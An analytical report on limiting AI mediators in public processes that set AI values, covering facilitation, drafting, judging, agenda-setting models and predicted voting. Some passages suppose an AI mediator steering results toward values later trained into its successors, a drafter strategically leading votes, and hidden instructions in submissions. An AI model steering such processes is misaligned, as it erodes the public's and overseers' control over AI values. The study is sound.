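# Restricting AI mediators to facilitation rather than drafting or judging

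## The tasks an AI can do in a process that sets values for AI

In a value-setting process, people decide what values or rules an AI system should follow. An AI mediator is a model that acts between the participants in a collective process, or between their contributions and the result. It may translate for them, sort their opinions, write the text they vote on, or pick the winning text. Some researchers want to limit the model to the lighter tasks, such as translating and sorting. When the process sets rules for AI, a model that writes or picks them may be doing so for its own successors.

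*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a democratic process for AI as having two inputs and one output. The inputs are a remit, meaning the question and its limits, and a constituent population, meaning everyone on whose behalf the process decides. The output is a decision, made by a representative group that organisers usually pick by lot. The decision may only inform the developer, take effect unless the developer uses a veto procedure fixed in advance, or bind the developer. A slanted text does less damage when the decision only informs the developer than when it is binding.

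Ovadya and colleagues argue that the legitimacy a company gains from a public process is worth giving up some of this power, and that such a process is less of a burden than forced compliance with regulation or a collapse of public trust. It can also break deadlocks inside a company over contested defaults, such as the balance between liberty and safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all experimented with such processes. Governments have a different motive. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) use the example of Denmark to argue that a country which builds its own model without writing its own rules ends up, at best, with the norms of the large commercial developers. They concede that whoever designs the procedure is already making value choices about who takes part and how to resolve disagreement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*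 likewise treats collective control as a matter of who takes part at which stage, and of how their input turns into influence over the outcome, which is the step where a mediator works.

### Three hundred people and a refusal scale

For example, suppose a developer invites 300 people, who speak several languages, to decide how readily its chatbot should refuse risky requests, such as how to pick a lock or which medicines are dangerous together. Each person is asked for a number from 0 (never refuse) to 10 (always refuse) and a reason. 140 people choose 3 because they think adults can judge for themselves, and 130 choose 7 because they think a chatbot cannot know who is asking. The remaining 30 reject a single number and want the chatbot to answer when only the person asking is at risk, but refuse when somebody else could get hurt. The average of the 270 numbers is about 4.9, which nobody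 chose.

The choice matters because training a model on values affects how often it refuses unsafe requests. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training language models on positive values raised their refusal rate, and training on negative values lowered it.

The first task is translation. If a Spanish speaker writes that the chatbot *debería negarse*, the model can render this as "should refuse" or, carelessly, as "must refuse". Someone who reads only the English will picture a 6 in the first case and a 9 in the second. One such error hardly matters among 300 people, but many errors that lean in the same direction do. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2026) suggests checking whether the AI translates some groups of citizens worse than others, whether it alters certain ideas, and whether it handles some languages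 better. Most participants need the model because they do not read both languages, so they cannot spot a bad translation directly.

Clarifying means helping a person say what she thinks, either by asking her a question or by offering a tidier version of her rough opinion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that coaches participants so that those who write less fluently do not lose out. Suppose a participant writes "it should be careful with medicines". If the model asks whether she worries about the person asking or about other people, she may discover that she belongs with the 30. If it asks instead whether she would want a child to get the answer, she will probably put down an 8. Both questions are reasonable. Having to approve the text that goes out under her name lets her catch bad wording, but it doesn't show her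 the question the model did not ask. Tessler and colleagues add that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which brings a further risk of manipulation.

Clustering groups opinions, or the people who hold them, by similarity. Here it would sort the 300 statements into a few labelled groups. Some platforms, such as Pol.is, instead use the votes that participants cast on one another's statements. Either way, the model or the person who sets it up decides what counts as similar, how many groups there are and what to call them. Using two groups would absorb the 30 into the lenient and strict camps and hide their position, while adding a third would make it visible. Statistical methods can suggest a number of groups, but they can't determine whether 30 people deserve their own.

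Mistakes in clustering are comparatively easy to find if the organisers publish the material. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes a tool, BCause, that sorts participants into "Key Positions" and links each position to its supporting claims and the transcript passages behind them. A participant can look up where the software put her and object. Pol.is goes further by publishing its algorithm (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, *Position*, 2026), so outsiders can also check the method.

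Facilitation means helping people express, understand or sort their own views without writing or choosing the result. It includes translating, clarifying and clustering.

### The live facilitator and the trouble with summaries

Suppose the 300 also meet online, in 30 rooms of ten, with an AI facilitator in each. The facilitator follows the conversation, prompts quiet members, changes the topic and occasionally recaps. Some of this work needs little intelligence. For example, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, one of the systems that Enríquez and colleagues review, automates turn-taking and runs a timed agenda. A language model has more discretion, because it chooses whom to draw out, which remarks to follow up and when to move on.

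The ten people in a room will notice if the facilitator keeps ignoring one of them, but someone has to compare transcripts across rooms to find that in 22 of the 30 it moved on just after somebody defended a low number. One model runs every room. Thirty human facilitators would have leanings too, but probably not the same ones.

Recaps raise a harder problem because summarising has no fixed place on the list of tasks. In *How Much Can AI Understand?*, a study of how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long discussions, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) describe "interpretive work" as the degree to which a system changes the raw material according to what it judges important. This ranges from lightly condensing the discussion to keeping only the points the system judges important. The more of this work the system does, the less the reader has to do and the more she depends on the system's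 judgment.

An AI mediator can summarize the same discussion by grouping people's answers or by stating a group position. "Five of you chose 3, three chose 7, and two said it depends on who could get hurt" groups the answers. "The group wants a cautious chatbot, with some exceptions" states a position, and replacing "the group wants" with "there should be" turns it into a draft rule. The second summary also implies an agreement that the group never reached, a danger that Cho and colleagues call false consensus. They recommend linking every summary to the original words and leaving the final interpretation to people. A ban on AI drafting that doesn't cover summaries would therefore still allow much of what it was meant to prevent.

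### Drafting and judging

Drafting is writing text that somebody puts forward as the group's position or rule. The drafter works from opinions, clusters and summaries to produce a rule or a group statement, which is a text that should express what the group jointly holds. For the 300 people, one possible draft is "the chatbot should refuse about half of all risky requests", which matches the average but would please almost nobody. Another is "the chatbot should answer when only the asker is at risk, and refuse when others are". Only 30 people held that view, but both large camps might accept it. A third, "the chatbot should refuse when in doubt", reads like a compromise but could amount to an 8 in practice.

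In all three cases, the input does not determine the output and the model fills the gap, which is not a mistake in the way a wrong translation is. Participants can read the draft and object to what is in it, but they are much less likely to notice the absence of a draft that the model never wrote. Checking is even harder when there are many opinions. Tessler and colleagues note that it is already difficult to evaluate a statement that an AI has built from 1,000 opinions, or even to tell whether the AI invented some of them.

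The quality of the writing matters as well as the content. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution for AI to include minority versions of disputed provisions, and they say the same body must write both versions. Otherwise, they argue, the minority text will be worse, which they call "a quiet way of losing an argument". They are writing about committees, but a model that wrote a clear argument for the strict case and a weak one for the lenient case would have the same effect.

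Judging is ranking, scoring or selecting candidate texts, including by predicting how participants would vote. The model works from the texts and whatever it knows about the participants. For example, it might read a paragraph from each of 300 people, predict how each person would rank 16 drafts, and apply an ordinary voting rule to the predicted rankings. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, selects its group statements in roughly this way.

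Tessler and colleagues separate such a system into parts, each of which can be unfair in a different way. The slate of drafts may leave out a view. The predicted ballots may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or in another language. The counting rule may give a minority too much or too little weight. Anyone with the ballots can recheck the count, but a participant cannot dispute a predicted ballot she has never seen. One remedy they propose is to let her see and correct it. Whoever drafts or shortlists the options also has agenda power, which is influence over a vote gained by choosing what people vote on.

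### Circularity

Circularity is the problem that an AI which helps to set values may shape the values later used to train or govern it or its successors. In the example, earlier training could have made the mediator lean towards caution. It might then translate a few hedged sentences as firm ones, place most of the 30 in the strict camp, and draft a rule that amounts to a 6, when the group on its own would have compromised on 5. This would be steering, which is a measurable shift of the result in some direction, caused by the mediator, whether or not anyone intended it. The developer could then adopt the 6 and train its next model on it, and that model would mediate the review a year later.

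Parts of this path already exist. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values of Anthropic's Claude models, credits several of those models in its acknowledgements with feedback and, in many cases, first-draft text. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train future versions. The path is still incomplete, because people at the company wrote most of the document and it did not come out of a public vote.

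Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes asking several models, 25 times each, whether they endorsed the constitution. Mythos Preview said yes every time, and every time it noted that the question was circular because the constitution had shaped the model. Claude Opus 4.6 raised this circularity in 13 of its 25 answers. A model's endorsement is poor evidence that this constitution is a good one if training would have led the model to endorse almost any constitution.

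A simple example shows how far a slant can carry when each process sets the values of the next mediator. Suppose the 300 people alone would settle on 5, the mediator leans to 7, and the result lands a quarter of the way from the people's number to the model's. The first process then adopts 5.5. If training works perfectly, the next model leans to 5.5, the second process adopts about 5.1, and the slant fades away. The slant lasts only if something renews it. For example, if the rest of its training makes each new model two points more cautious than the adopted rule, the rule settles at about 5.7. That is further from 5 than the result of a single slanted process, but the slant does not keep growing.

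This assumes that people will keep wanting 5, and they may not. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group in which people and one AI keep learning from each other's beliefs about an unknown quantity. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes their own, so they count their own views twice. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, the group is certain not to converge on the truth. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

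The result applies only partly here, because it concerns many rounds of exchange about a question with a true answer, and "how often should a chatbot refuse?" may not have one. The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in people's messages after new GPT versions were released, but also some increases over time.

Circularity arises when an AI mediator steers the result of a process and a developer trains later models on that result. It doesn't require intent, unlike manipulation, such as a developer telling the mediator to play down the lenient answers. It also differs from ordinary error. A model that garbles one Turkish sentence in twenty at random makes the result noisier, and a better translator fixes that. If the same slanted mediator ran a consultation on bus routes, it might well influence the routes, but there would be no circularity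 because the result wouldn't shape later models.

### Two forms of the restriction

The strict form of the proposal bars the AI from both drafting and judging. It may translate, ask questions, group opinions and keep a discussion moving. For the 300, this could mean that a committee of participants writes two or three versions of the rule and everybody votes. The AI may still write recaps that list positions, as long as they don't declare what the group thinks.

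Enríquez and colleagues defend a similar restriction. They distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements, and they hold that the AI should never make judgments or reach conclusions for the participants. Their version is slightly less strict than it sounds, because they approve of algorithms that rank participants' responses by how much agreement the responses attract across social divides. If such a ranking decides what the group votes on, the algorithm is judging, even though people wrote all the responses.

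The looser form of the restriction lets the AI draft, as long as people amend the drafts and choose among them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts before the group sees them, and in their procedure participants criticise and rank the statements. How much protection this gives depends on how much people change the drafts. A group that wants a 5 cannot get it just by choosing among three drafts that all amount to a 6 or more.

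People may still want the help. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), several team members wanted a future AI to go beyond summarising and offer assessments when the team had to converge on a decision. Some also questioned whether an AI's advice had any legitimate place in it. We therefore need to find out which tasks give a model the most room to shape the values that its developer will later train into it or its successors, and what people lose if they take those tasks back.

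## Arguments for and against limiting the mediator's role

Critics of AI mediators object to more than drafting and judging. A few of their arguments would also rule out facilitation, and one is much weaker if the model drafts with a different aim. Most of these critics have parliaments and citizens' assemblies in mind, so applying their arguments to a process whose result trains later models requires some care.

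### Finding agreement or writing it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish discovering consensus from generating it because they value deliberation largely for its effect on participants, who learn something, justify their views to one another and sometimes change their minds. An AI that supplies the agreement may produce a text that everybody accepts without any of this happening. Enríquez and colleagues think people then also have less reason to treat the agreement as binding.

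Finding agreement is different because it corrects participants' mistaken beliefs about each other. Suppose the 140 lenient participants believe that the strict camp wants the chatbot to refuse everything. Showing them a chart of where the 130 strict participants stand would correct this belief without recommending anything. Software could also show that many people in both camps had voted for a sentence written by one of the 30. A person wrote that sentence, and anyone can count the votes.

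This is a real argument for a limit by task, but the line is hard to hold in practice. Enríquez and colleagues' main example of finding agreement, a 2023 project by Konya and colleagues, also included drafting and some judging. The project ranked participants' responses by how much support they had across demographic divides. According to *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), a language model then summarised the responses that divided people least, wrote policy proposals based on them, and helped to score how close each proposal came to those responses. Staff picked some of the proposals, experts refined them, and participants commented and voted.

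Even if both camps voted for "think about who could get hurt", someone would still have to turn that sentence into a written rule the developer can train on. Enríquez and colleagues seem to expect that an AI will sometimes do this, because their safeguards include having people validate AI-generated content and offering several options instead of a single recommendation.

### Giving the losers a reason to accept

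Lazar and Manuali go further and want language models kept "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They argue that democracy lets people with conflicting interests live together partly because its procedures give the losers a reason to accept defeat. Someone who loses a majority vote can understand the rule and check the count. If a language model produces the result, she can't inspect how the model reached it, and a rerun with a different random seed might produce a different one. She also can't rule out that the model was biased or that somebody manipulated it with instructions hidden in the submitted text.

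In the example, a member of the strict camp who loses by 160 votes to 140 knows why she lost, but if the organisers tell her that the model scored the lenient draft highest, she doesn't know why it did. This is a strong argument against judging. It is weaker against drafting, because people can still inspect the final count if they vote on the drafts. The argument also applies to clustering when a language model scores how similar two statements are, which Lazar and Manuali count as an opaque step. It would not apply to grouping people by their votes with a published algorithm.

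They have different doubts about drafting. People may like a generated statement only because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, as with "the chatbot should refuse when in doubt". They also doubt that politics is short of proposals. This second doubt is plausible for taxes, where parties and interest groups produce proposals all the time, but few organisations publish competing rules on what a chatbot should tell people about lock-picking, so a new option could be worth more there.

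Lazar and Manuali call facilitation "much more benign", but they don't think a lack of facilitators is the obstacle to deliberation, since most people are unwilling to spend the time. They would accept AI summaries if these were accurate, but would judge them by a higher standard than human ones, because organisers can hold a person to account for a bad summary and the biases of many people tend to cancel out.

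However, the paper largely exempts this case. Lazar and Manuali see "little harm" in using language models when the public helps to design chatbots, because equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's coercive power than for a chatbot's conversational norms. Taken literally, their argument does not support a strict limit on the mediator's role in a value-setting process.

I doubt that the exemption can cover every such process. It makes sense for a rule about tone, but a rule about when a model helps with dangerous requests or disobeys its user affects far more people and can do more damage. Circularity also strengthens their argument about losers. Someone on the losing side could reply that the developer had trained the model to prefer the rule it picked, and nobody could easily show that she was wrong.

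### Consensus as the goal

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects to the purpose of the Habermas Machine. He argues that its design leaves no room for a discussion to end without agreement, which would count as a failure of the machine. He points out that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas requires people to be open to agreement when they argue, but doesn't require them to reach it. In a democratic debate, he adds, people must be able to contest anything, including the procedure, and every result must stay open to challenge.

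An honest result for the 300 people might be that two camps remain far apart and that 30 people have suggested an exception. A system that must return a single statement will look for wording that both camps can accept. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also thinks that AI can help deliberation, but that a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement and moral inclusivity.

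These objections are to the aim of reaching consensus, which an AI can pursue through almost any task. A facilitator can press for agreement through its choice of questions, and a human committee told to find a compromise can press for it too. A drafter doesn't have to seek consensus. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could set out the differences that the group recognises as legitimate, which would clarify what a later vote or negotiation has to settle. The objections therefore support telling the mediator to report disagreement more than they support forbidding it to draft. Judging is harder to defend, because a system that picks the text with the highest predicted approval favours consensus by design.

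Palomo Hernández's other main complaint is that participants never talk to each other. They write and rank alone, on four occasions, and the AI does the rest. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), likewise denies that this is deliberation, since people build trust and respect by dealing with one another directly. If they are right, private coaching by a chatbot is also suspect, as is Pol.is, which doesn't let participants reply to each other. But the complaint would mostly not apply to a group that argued face to face for two days and then asked an AI for three drafts. It implies that people should meet, whichever tasks the AI does.

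Sætra also worries that participants may examine an AI's text less critically if they think of it as neutral. That would undermine the looser form of the restriction, which relies on people to amend the AI's drafts. But one-to-one facilitation has a similar weakness. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted.

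Palomo Hernández says that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation too. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) also question citizens' assemblies, with or without AI, and would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements. A developer who accepted this would negotiate with organised groups instead of consulting 300 individuals, and how tasks are divided between people and software would hardly matter.

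### What people lose without an AI drafter

Tessler and colleagues make the most developed case for letting AI mediators write. They begin with a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that mass participation, political equality and real deliberation conflict with one another. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require voters to think carefully about the issue. A citizens' assembly lets a small group do so but excludes everyone else. Open online forums let anyone join in, but the best-organised voices tend to dominate.

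AI synthesis could ease this conflict because a human mediator can combine five opinions into one statement, but not a thousand. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI drafts a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everyone. People can inspect the text at every level.

The drawback is that the AI now drafts three times in a row. If each draft moved the result 0.3 points towards refusal and nobody corrected it, the final rule would be 0.9 points stricter than the participants wanted. Corrections at the tables help only if people can also amend the texts drafted at higher levels.

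The need for scale also justifies using AI to read opinions more than using it to write. Nobody can absorb 1,000 opinions in an afternoon, but once software has sorted them into a dozen groups, with links to the original words, a few people can draft a one-page rule in about that time. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and they expect AI to make larger numbers possible by prompting reflection, clustering and summarising opinions, and moderating discussion. The strict limit therefore reduces participation less than the trilemma suggests. It reduces speed more, since a model can redraft within seconds after every round of criticism and a committee can't. It may also reduce equality if the confident writers end up on the committee.

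People who draft have their own biases. Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed the EU's 2023 European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds. In such panels, facilitators summarise and categorise what participants say, and the organisers' team pools the proposals and draws up the final set for the vote. This gives the staff a good deal of power over the agenda. They describe the panel's recommendations as very friendly to business, although their account doesn't show that the staff caused this. In a value-setting process, the equivalent staff might well work for the developer.

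A ban on AI drafting gives the power to shape a rule's wording to somebody else, who may use it no better. It does interrupt the circularity of a model helping to write the rules that train its successor. A slanted employee can still write a slanted rule, but the next employee won't have learned their values by training on it, as the next model would. This benefit shrinks if committee members privately ask a chatbot to write their drafts.

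The ban also leaves the AI with some tasks that aren't neutral. Enríquez and colleagues report that a chatbot which only asked people to set out arguments made their positions less extreme. Many organisers would welcome that, but among the 300 participants it could draw those who answered 2 or 9 towards the middle and change the result.

Tessler and colleagues reply that the AI's texts are only proposals, which people can criticise, refine and reject. They would even let the AI propose a plan that no participant had suggested, as a provocation. If a human facilitator edits the drafts first, a named person is responsible for them, but she too may miss what the model left out unless she has read the participants' opinions herself.

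*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more thorough check. The AI drafts the text, and the software links each clause to the contributions apparently behind it. To test a link, the software removes those contributions and generates the clause again. If the clause comes back much the same, the contributions probably didn't produce it, and the model may have supplied the idea. Participants can challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three per round, and people can ratify or veto the final text. The design has no results yet. It could catch an invented clause, but it would be less able to detect a slanted choice among genuine contributions.

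Zaghouani calls the layer in which the AI drafts "facilitation", so a company could promise that its AI will only facilitate and still let it write the rule.

### The same quarrel among human mediators

Human mediators have argued over the word "facilitation" for decades. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, set out a grid for classifying what mediators do, partly to help people choose a mediator. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other concerns how broadly the mediator defines the problem. According to ADR Times' *The Riskin Grid*, facilitative mediators improve communication and treat the parties as the experts on their own situation. An evaluative mediator weighs each side's case, predicts what will happen in court and suggests a settlement.

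In *"Evaluative" Mediation Is an Oxymoron*, Kovach and Love (1996) argued that evaluation isn't mediation, because an assessment always favours one side and so endangers the mediator's neutrality. They count a mediator who proposes settlement terms as evaluative, so in this report's terms they would bar the mediator from both drafting and judging. This makes their position the closest human precedent for restricting AI mediators to facilitation.

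The claim soon became narrower, and by 2000 the dispute was mostly about labelling the process honestly. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) accepts that many mediators evaluate and that mixing evaluation with facilitation can be useful, but insists that the evaluation should be called something else. Love and Kovach (2000), in *ADR*, recommend calling the combination a "mixed process" so that the parties know what they are choosing.

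Other writers distrust the distinction between facilitative and evaluative mediation. Irvine (2013), in *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*, noticed that mediators were using "evaluative" as a criticism, and mentions a colleague who confessed that somebody had asked her for evaluative mediation and wondered if this was OK. Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, considers both models misleading and based on false assumptions. Riskin also came to prefer other terms, "elicitive" and "directive". These suit AI mediators rather well, because a question can be directive, such as asking a participant whether she would want a child to get the answer.

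The demand for honest labels applies easily to AI, since organisers can tell participants that a model wrote the options and offer them a process in which it doesn't. The argument from consent applies less well, because two parties who hire an evaluative mediator accept the risk for themselves, while 300 participants would accept it for everyone who later uses the chatbot. The concern about neutrality is, if anything, stronger for an AI, since the company that built the mediator has to follow the resulting rule and may have preferences about it.

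### The mediator's draft at Camp David

Drafting is central to one well-known method of human mediation, the single negotiating text or one-text procedure, devised by the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. As *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) explains, a neutral third party collects each side's real interests, drafts an interim proposal and invites criticism of it. In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and William Ury stress that the mediator doesn't ask anyone to accept the early drafts. She revises the text until she can't improve it further, and only then asks each side for a yes or a no.

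Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, traces how US President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in September 1978. Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin fell out within days. Once they had stopped speaking, according to DocsTeach, Carter worked through proposals with each leader in turn. Fisher and Ury count some 23 drafts over 13 days. The summit produced two framework agreements, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following year.

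Camp David shows that a mediator can write the text, keep the parties apart and still help them reach an agreement that lasts. Carter also had a stake in the outcome. The United States had its own aims in the region, and *"Getting Control" at Camp David*, a set of reading notes on a history of the summit, records that his approval rating had fallen to 40 percent that August. The example therefore counts against the view that only a neutral party may draft.

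But Sadat and Begin had protections that the 300 would lack. Each had advisers to go through the drafts line by line, and each could have prevented an agreement by refusing to sign. A single participant in a consultation has no veto. If the whole group rejects the text, the developer may write the rule alone, so the drafter loses much less from a refusal.

Organisers can copy some of the Camp David method by asking for criticism before approval, letting each camp appoint its own reader for the drafts, and keeping every version. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit records that multiple annotated drafts of the frameworks survive, and historians can use them to follow the changes. The summit is also a warning about absent parties, since no Palestinian representatives took part even though one of the frameworks dealt with the future of the West Bank and Gaza.

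### The EU's line between tasks

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes a version of this distinction. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which bring duties such as documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for an assessment. It can also qualify if it detects patterns in earlier decisions, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. The Act's explanatory recitals give examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories, polishing the language of an existing text and translating documents.

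Much of this resembles facilitation, but the examples are easier than the tasks in a value-setting process. Sorting applications by type is routine, while deciding whether 30 people with an unusual view get their own group could materially influence the outcome, even though software might use the same technique for both. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles individuals. Using a named participant's writing to predict how she would vote would probably count as profiling, so this form of judging would be high-risk.

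Under the Act, the duties for the listed uses were to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Either way, the list covers few value-setting processes. It includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, though the recitals limit this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. It also includes AI meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A developer's consultation about when its chatbot should refuse requests normally falls outside these categories, so a company that wants to restrict an AI mediator's tasks in such a consultation has to do so voluntarily.

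## Formal models of influence through wording, options and selection

A company that voluntarily limits its mediator has to judge how much a slanted AI model could change the result through each task. Some of the relevant formal models predate chatbots and cover committee chairs and school boards, who also decide what other people can vote on. Newer work covers votes that software predicts, messages that software rewrites, and AI systems that learn from people they have already influenced. All of these models simplify heavily, and their numbers are useful mainly for comparing one task with another.

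### One text and a fallback

The standard model of agenda power comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which was written with local school budgets in mind. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes one budget and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, the budget falls back to a level fixed in advance by law. Each voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. The setter knows these preferences and wants to spend as much as possible.

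To apply this to the refusal scale, suppose that the 30 people who wanted a conditional rule choose 5 when the organisers insist on a number. There are then 140 people at 3, 30 at 5 and 130 at 7. The median voter, the one in the middle when everybody lines up by preference, is at 5. The chatbot's current rule is equivalent to a 2 and stays in force if the vote fails. Each person votes for whichever rule is closer to her own number.

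An AI drafts a single text at 7.9. The 130 vote for it, and so do the 30, because 7.9 is 2.9 points from their preferred position of 5, while the current rule is 3 points away. The text passes by 160 votes to 140, although it is stricter than anyone wanted.

The drafter can get anything up to almost 8, which is as far above the median as the fallback is below it. A fallback of 3 would lower this ceiling to 7, and a fallback of 5 would leave the drafter no power, since a majority would vote down any other text. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the fallback is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter can pass, and usually raises it.

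In the 1970s, Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, in which government programmes would periodically have to justify their whole budget from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because legislators who fear having no programme at all will accept an expensive one. An organiser who promises the 300 a blank page, with no rule if they reject the draft, would make the same mistake. A developer's consultation also lacks one of the model's safeguards, because the law sets the fallback for a school budget, whereas a developer may control both the mediator and what happens if participants reject the draft.

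Free amendment removes the drafter's advantage. If anyone may propose an alternative to the 7.9, somebody in the lenient camp can propose a 6, which wins by 170 to 130. A 5 then beats the 6 by the same margin, and no other text beats the 5. This is a good argument for the looser form of the restriction, in which the AI drafts and people amend, provided participants have time to write rival texts and a real vote decides between them.

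A drafter can influence the outcome without scheming. Romer and Rosenthal also consider a setter whose favourite number is the highest, and who proposes that number whenever it can pass. A model that leaned towards 7 would propose 7, and it would pass. Getting 7.9 takes both a motive and a good knowledge of the voters, though an AI that has read 300 explanations probably knows its voters better than a school superintendent does.

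The theory predicts that Oregon school districts with a small base in 1916 would be spending more sixty years later, because each district's fallback depended on a formula tied to its 1916 finances. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test of this prediction when they published. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), adds uncertain turnout and a series of votes to the model.

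All of this assumes that voters understand what they are voting on. If the draft is vague, such as "the chatbot should refuse when in doubt", even a fallback of 5 offers little protection, because people may think the draft is also a 5 and pick whichever rule has the nicer wording.

### A drafter that keeps proposing

A real rule also has several parts, such as what to do about medicines, what to do about locks, and how much the chatbot should explain a refusal. An AI can offer a new version after every vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who does this for a fixed number of rounds, each time pitting a new proposal against the winner of the last vote.

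Ali and colleagues show that an agenda setter can often get its way even when voters think ahead. If the policy has three or more dimensions and there are enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite outcome, or something arbitrarily close to it, wherever the process starts. Political scientists have known since the 1970s that a setter can lead short-sighted voters to almost any outcome, but later work had suggested that voters' foresight would limit this power.

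Their small example is worth following. There are four possible rules, and the drafter likes A best, then B, then C, then D. The current rule is D. Three voters rank them as follows:

- The first voter prefers D, then A, B and C.
- The second prefers B, then C, D and A.
- The third prefers C, then D, A and B.

Two of the three prefer C to D, two prefer B to C, and two prefer A to B. The drafter therefore proposes C, then B, then A, and wins every vote. The group ends up with A, which all three voters like less than D, the rule they began with.

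Voters who foresaw this would still accept C in the first round. If they rejected it, the drafter would have two rounds left, enough to get from D to B, which the first and third voters dislike even more than A.

This result is a worst case. It assumes a drafter with a goal and a plan, and a model that merely leans in one direction has no such plan. It also assumes that only the drafter can make proposals and that the last round is fixed. Ali and colleagues cite work in which the chance to reopen the decision indefinitely severely limits the setter. But the result does cast some doubt on fast redrafting, one of the main attractions of an AI drafter. It also suggests voting on separate questions separately, because bundling them gives the setter room to steer the outcome. The setter's method usually fails when there are only one or two dimensions.

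### Counting votes that nobody cast

Judging can go wrong even if the model has no preference about the outcome. Suppose five people must choose between a lenient and a strict text, and three of them prefer the lenient one. Instead of asking them to vote, the organisers have a model read what each person wrote and predict her vote. It is right 75% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The lenient text wins if it gets at least three predicted votes, which can happen in these ways:

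- The model reads all three lenient people correctly. The chance is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.422, and the other two predictions don't matter.
- It reads exactly two of them correctly (0.422) and also mistakes at least one strict person for a lenient one (0.4375). The chance of both is 0.185.
- It reads only one of them correctly (0.141) and mistakes both strict people for lenient ones (0.0625). The chance of both is 0.009.

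These add up to about 0.615, so a model that predicts three people in four correctly picks the majority's text only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If all five had agreed, it would have picked their preferred text about 90% of the time. Predicted votes are least reliable when the group is closely divided, which is also when people care most about a proper count.

Independent errors matter less in larger groups. If 300 people split 180 to 120, the same proportions as before, the model picks the right text about 97% of the time, because most of its mistakes about lenient people cancel out against its mistakes about strict ones.

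Errors that lean one way don't cancel. Suppose the model still classifies 75% of the 300 people correctly, but all 75 mistakes are lenient people it classifies as strict, perhaps because they write cautiously. It then counts 105 lenient votes and 195 strict ones, so the wrong text wins. With five people and the same lean, the right text wins only about 20% of the time, and adding participants makes the wrong result more likely. The published accuracy of 75% would not show whether the errors lean one way.

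Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, examined how to count predicted votes when there are more than two options. They worked with a non-profit that decides which organisation gets each donation of food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made roughly 100 choices between pairs of recipients. Software learned from these choices to predict how each person would rank hundreds of recipients, and it got about 90% of individual comparisons right. At that accuracy, the five-person vote above would give the correct result about 78% of the time.

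Kahng and colleagues found that the effect of prediction errors depends on the counting rule. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option more points the higher she ranks it, and the points are added up. They proved that if one option clearly leads another in the true rankings, the chance that prediction errors will reverse their order under this rule shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The guarantee does not extend to a large family of rules that follow the majority in each pairwise contest. For these rules, they constructed a case in which errors would probably reverse the order of two options despite comfortable margins.

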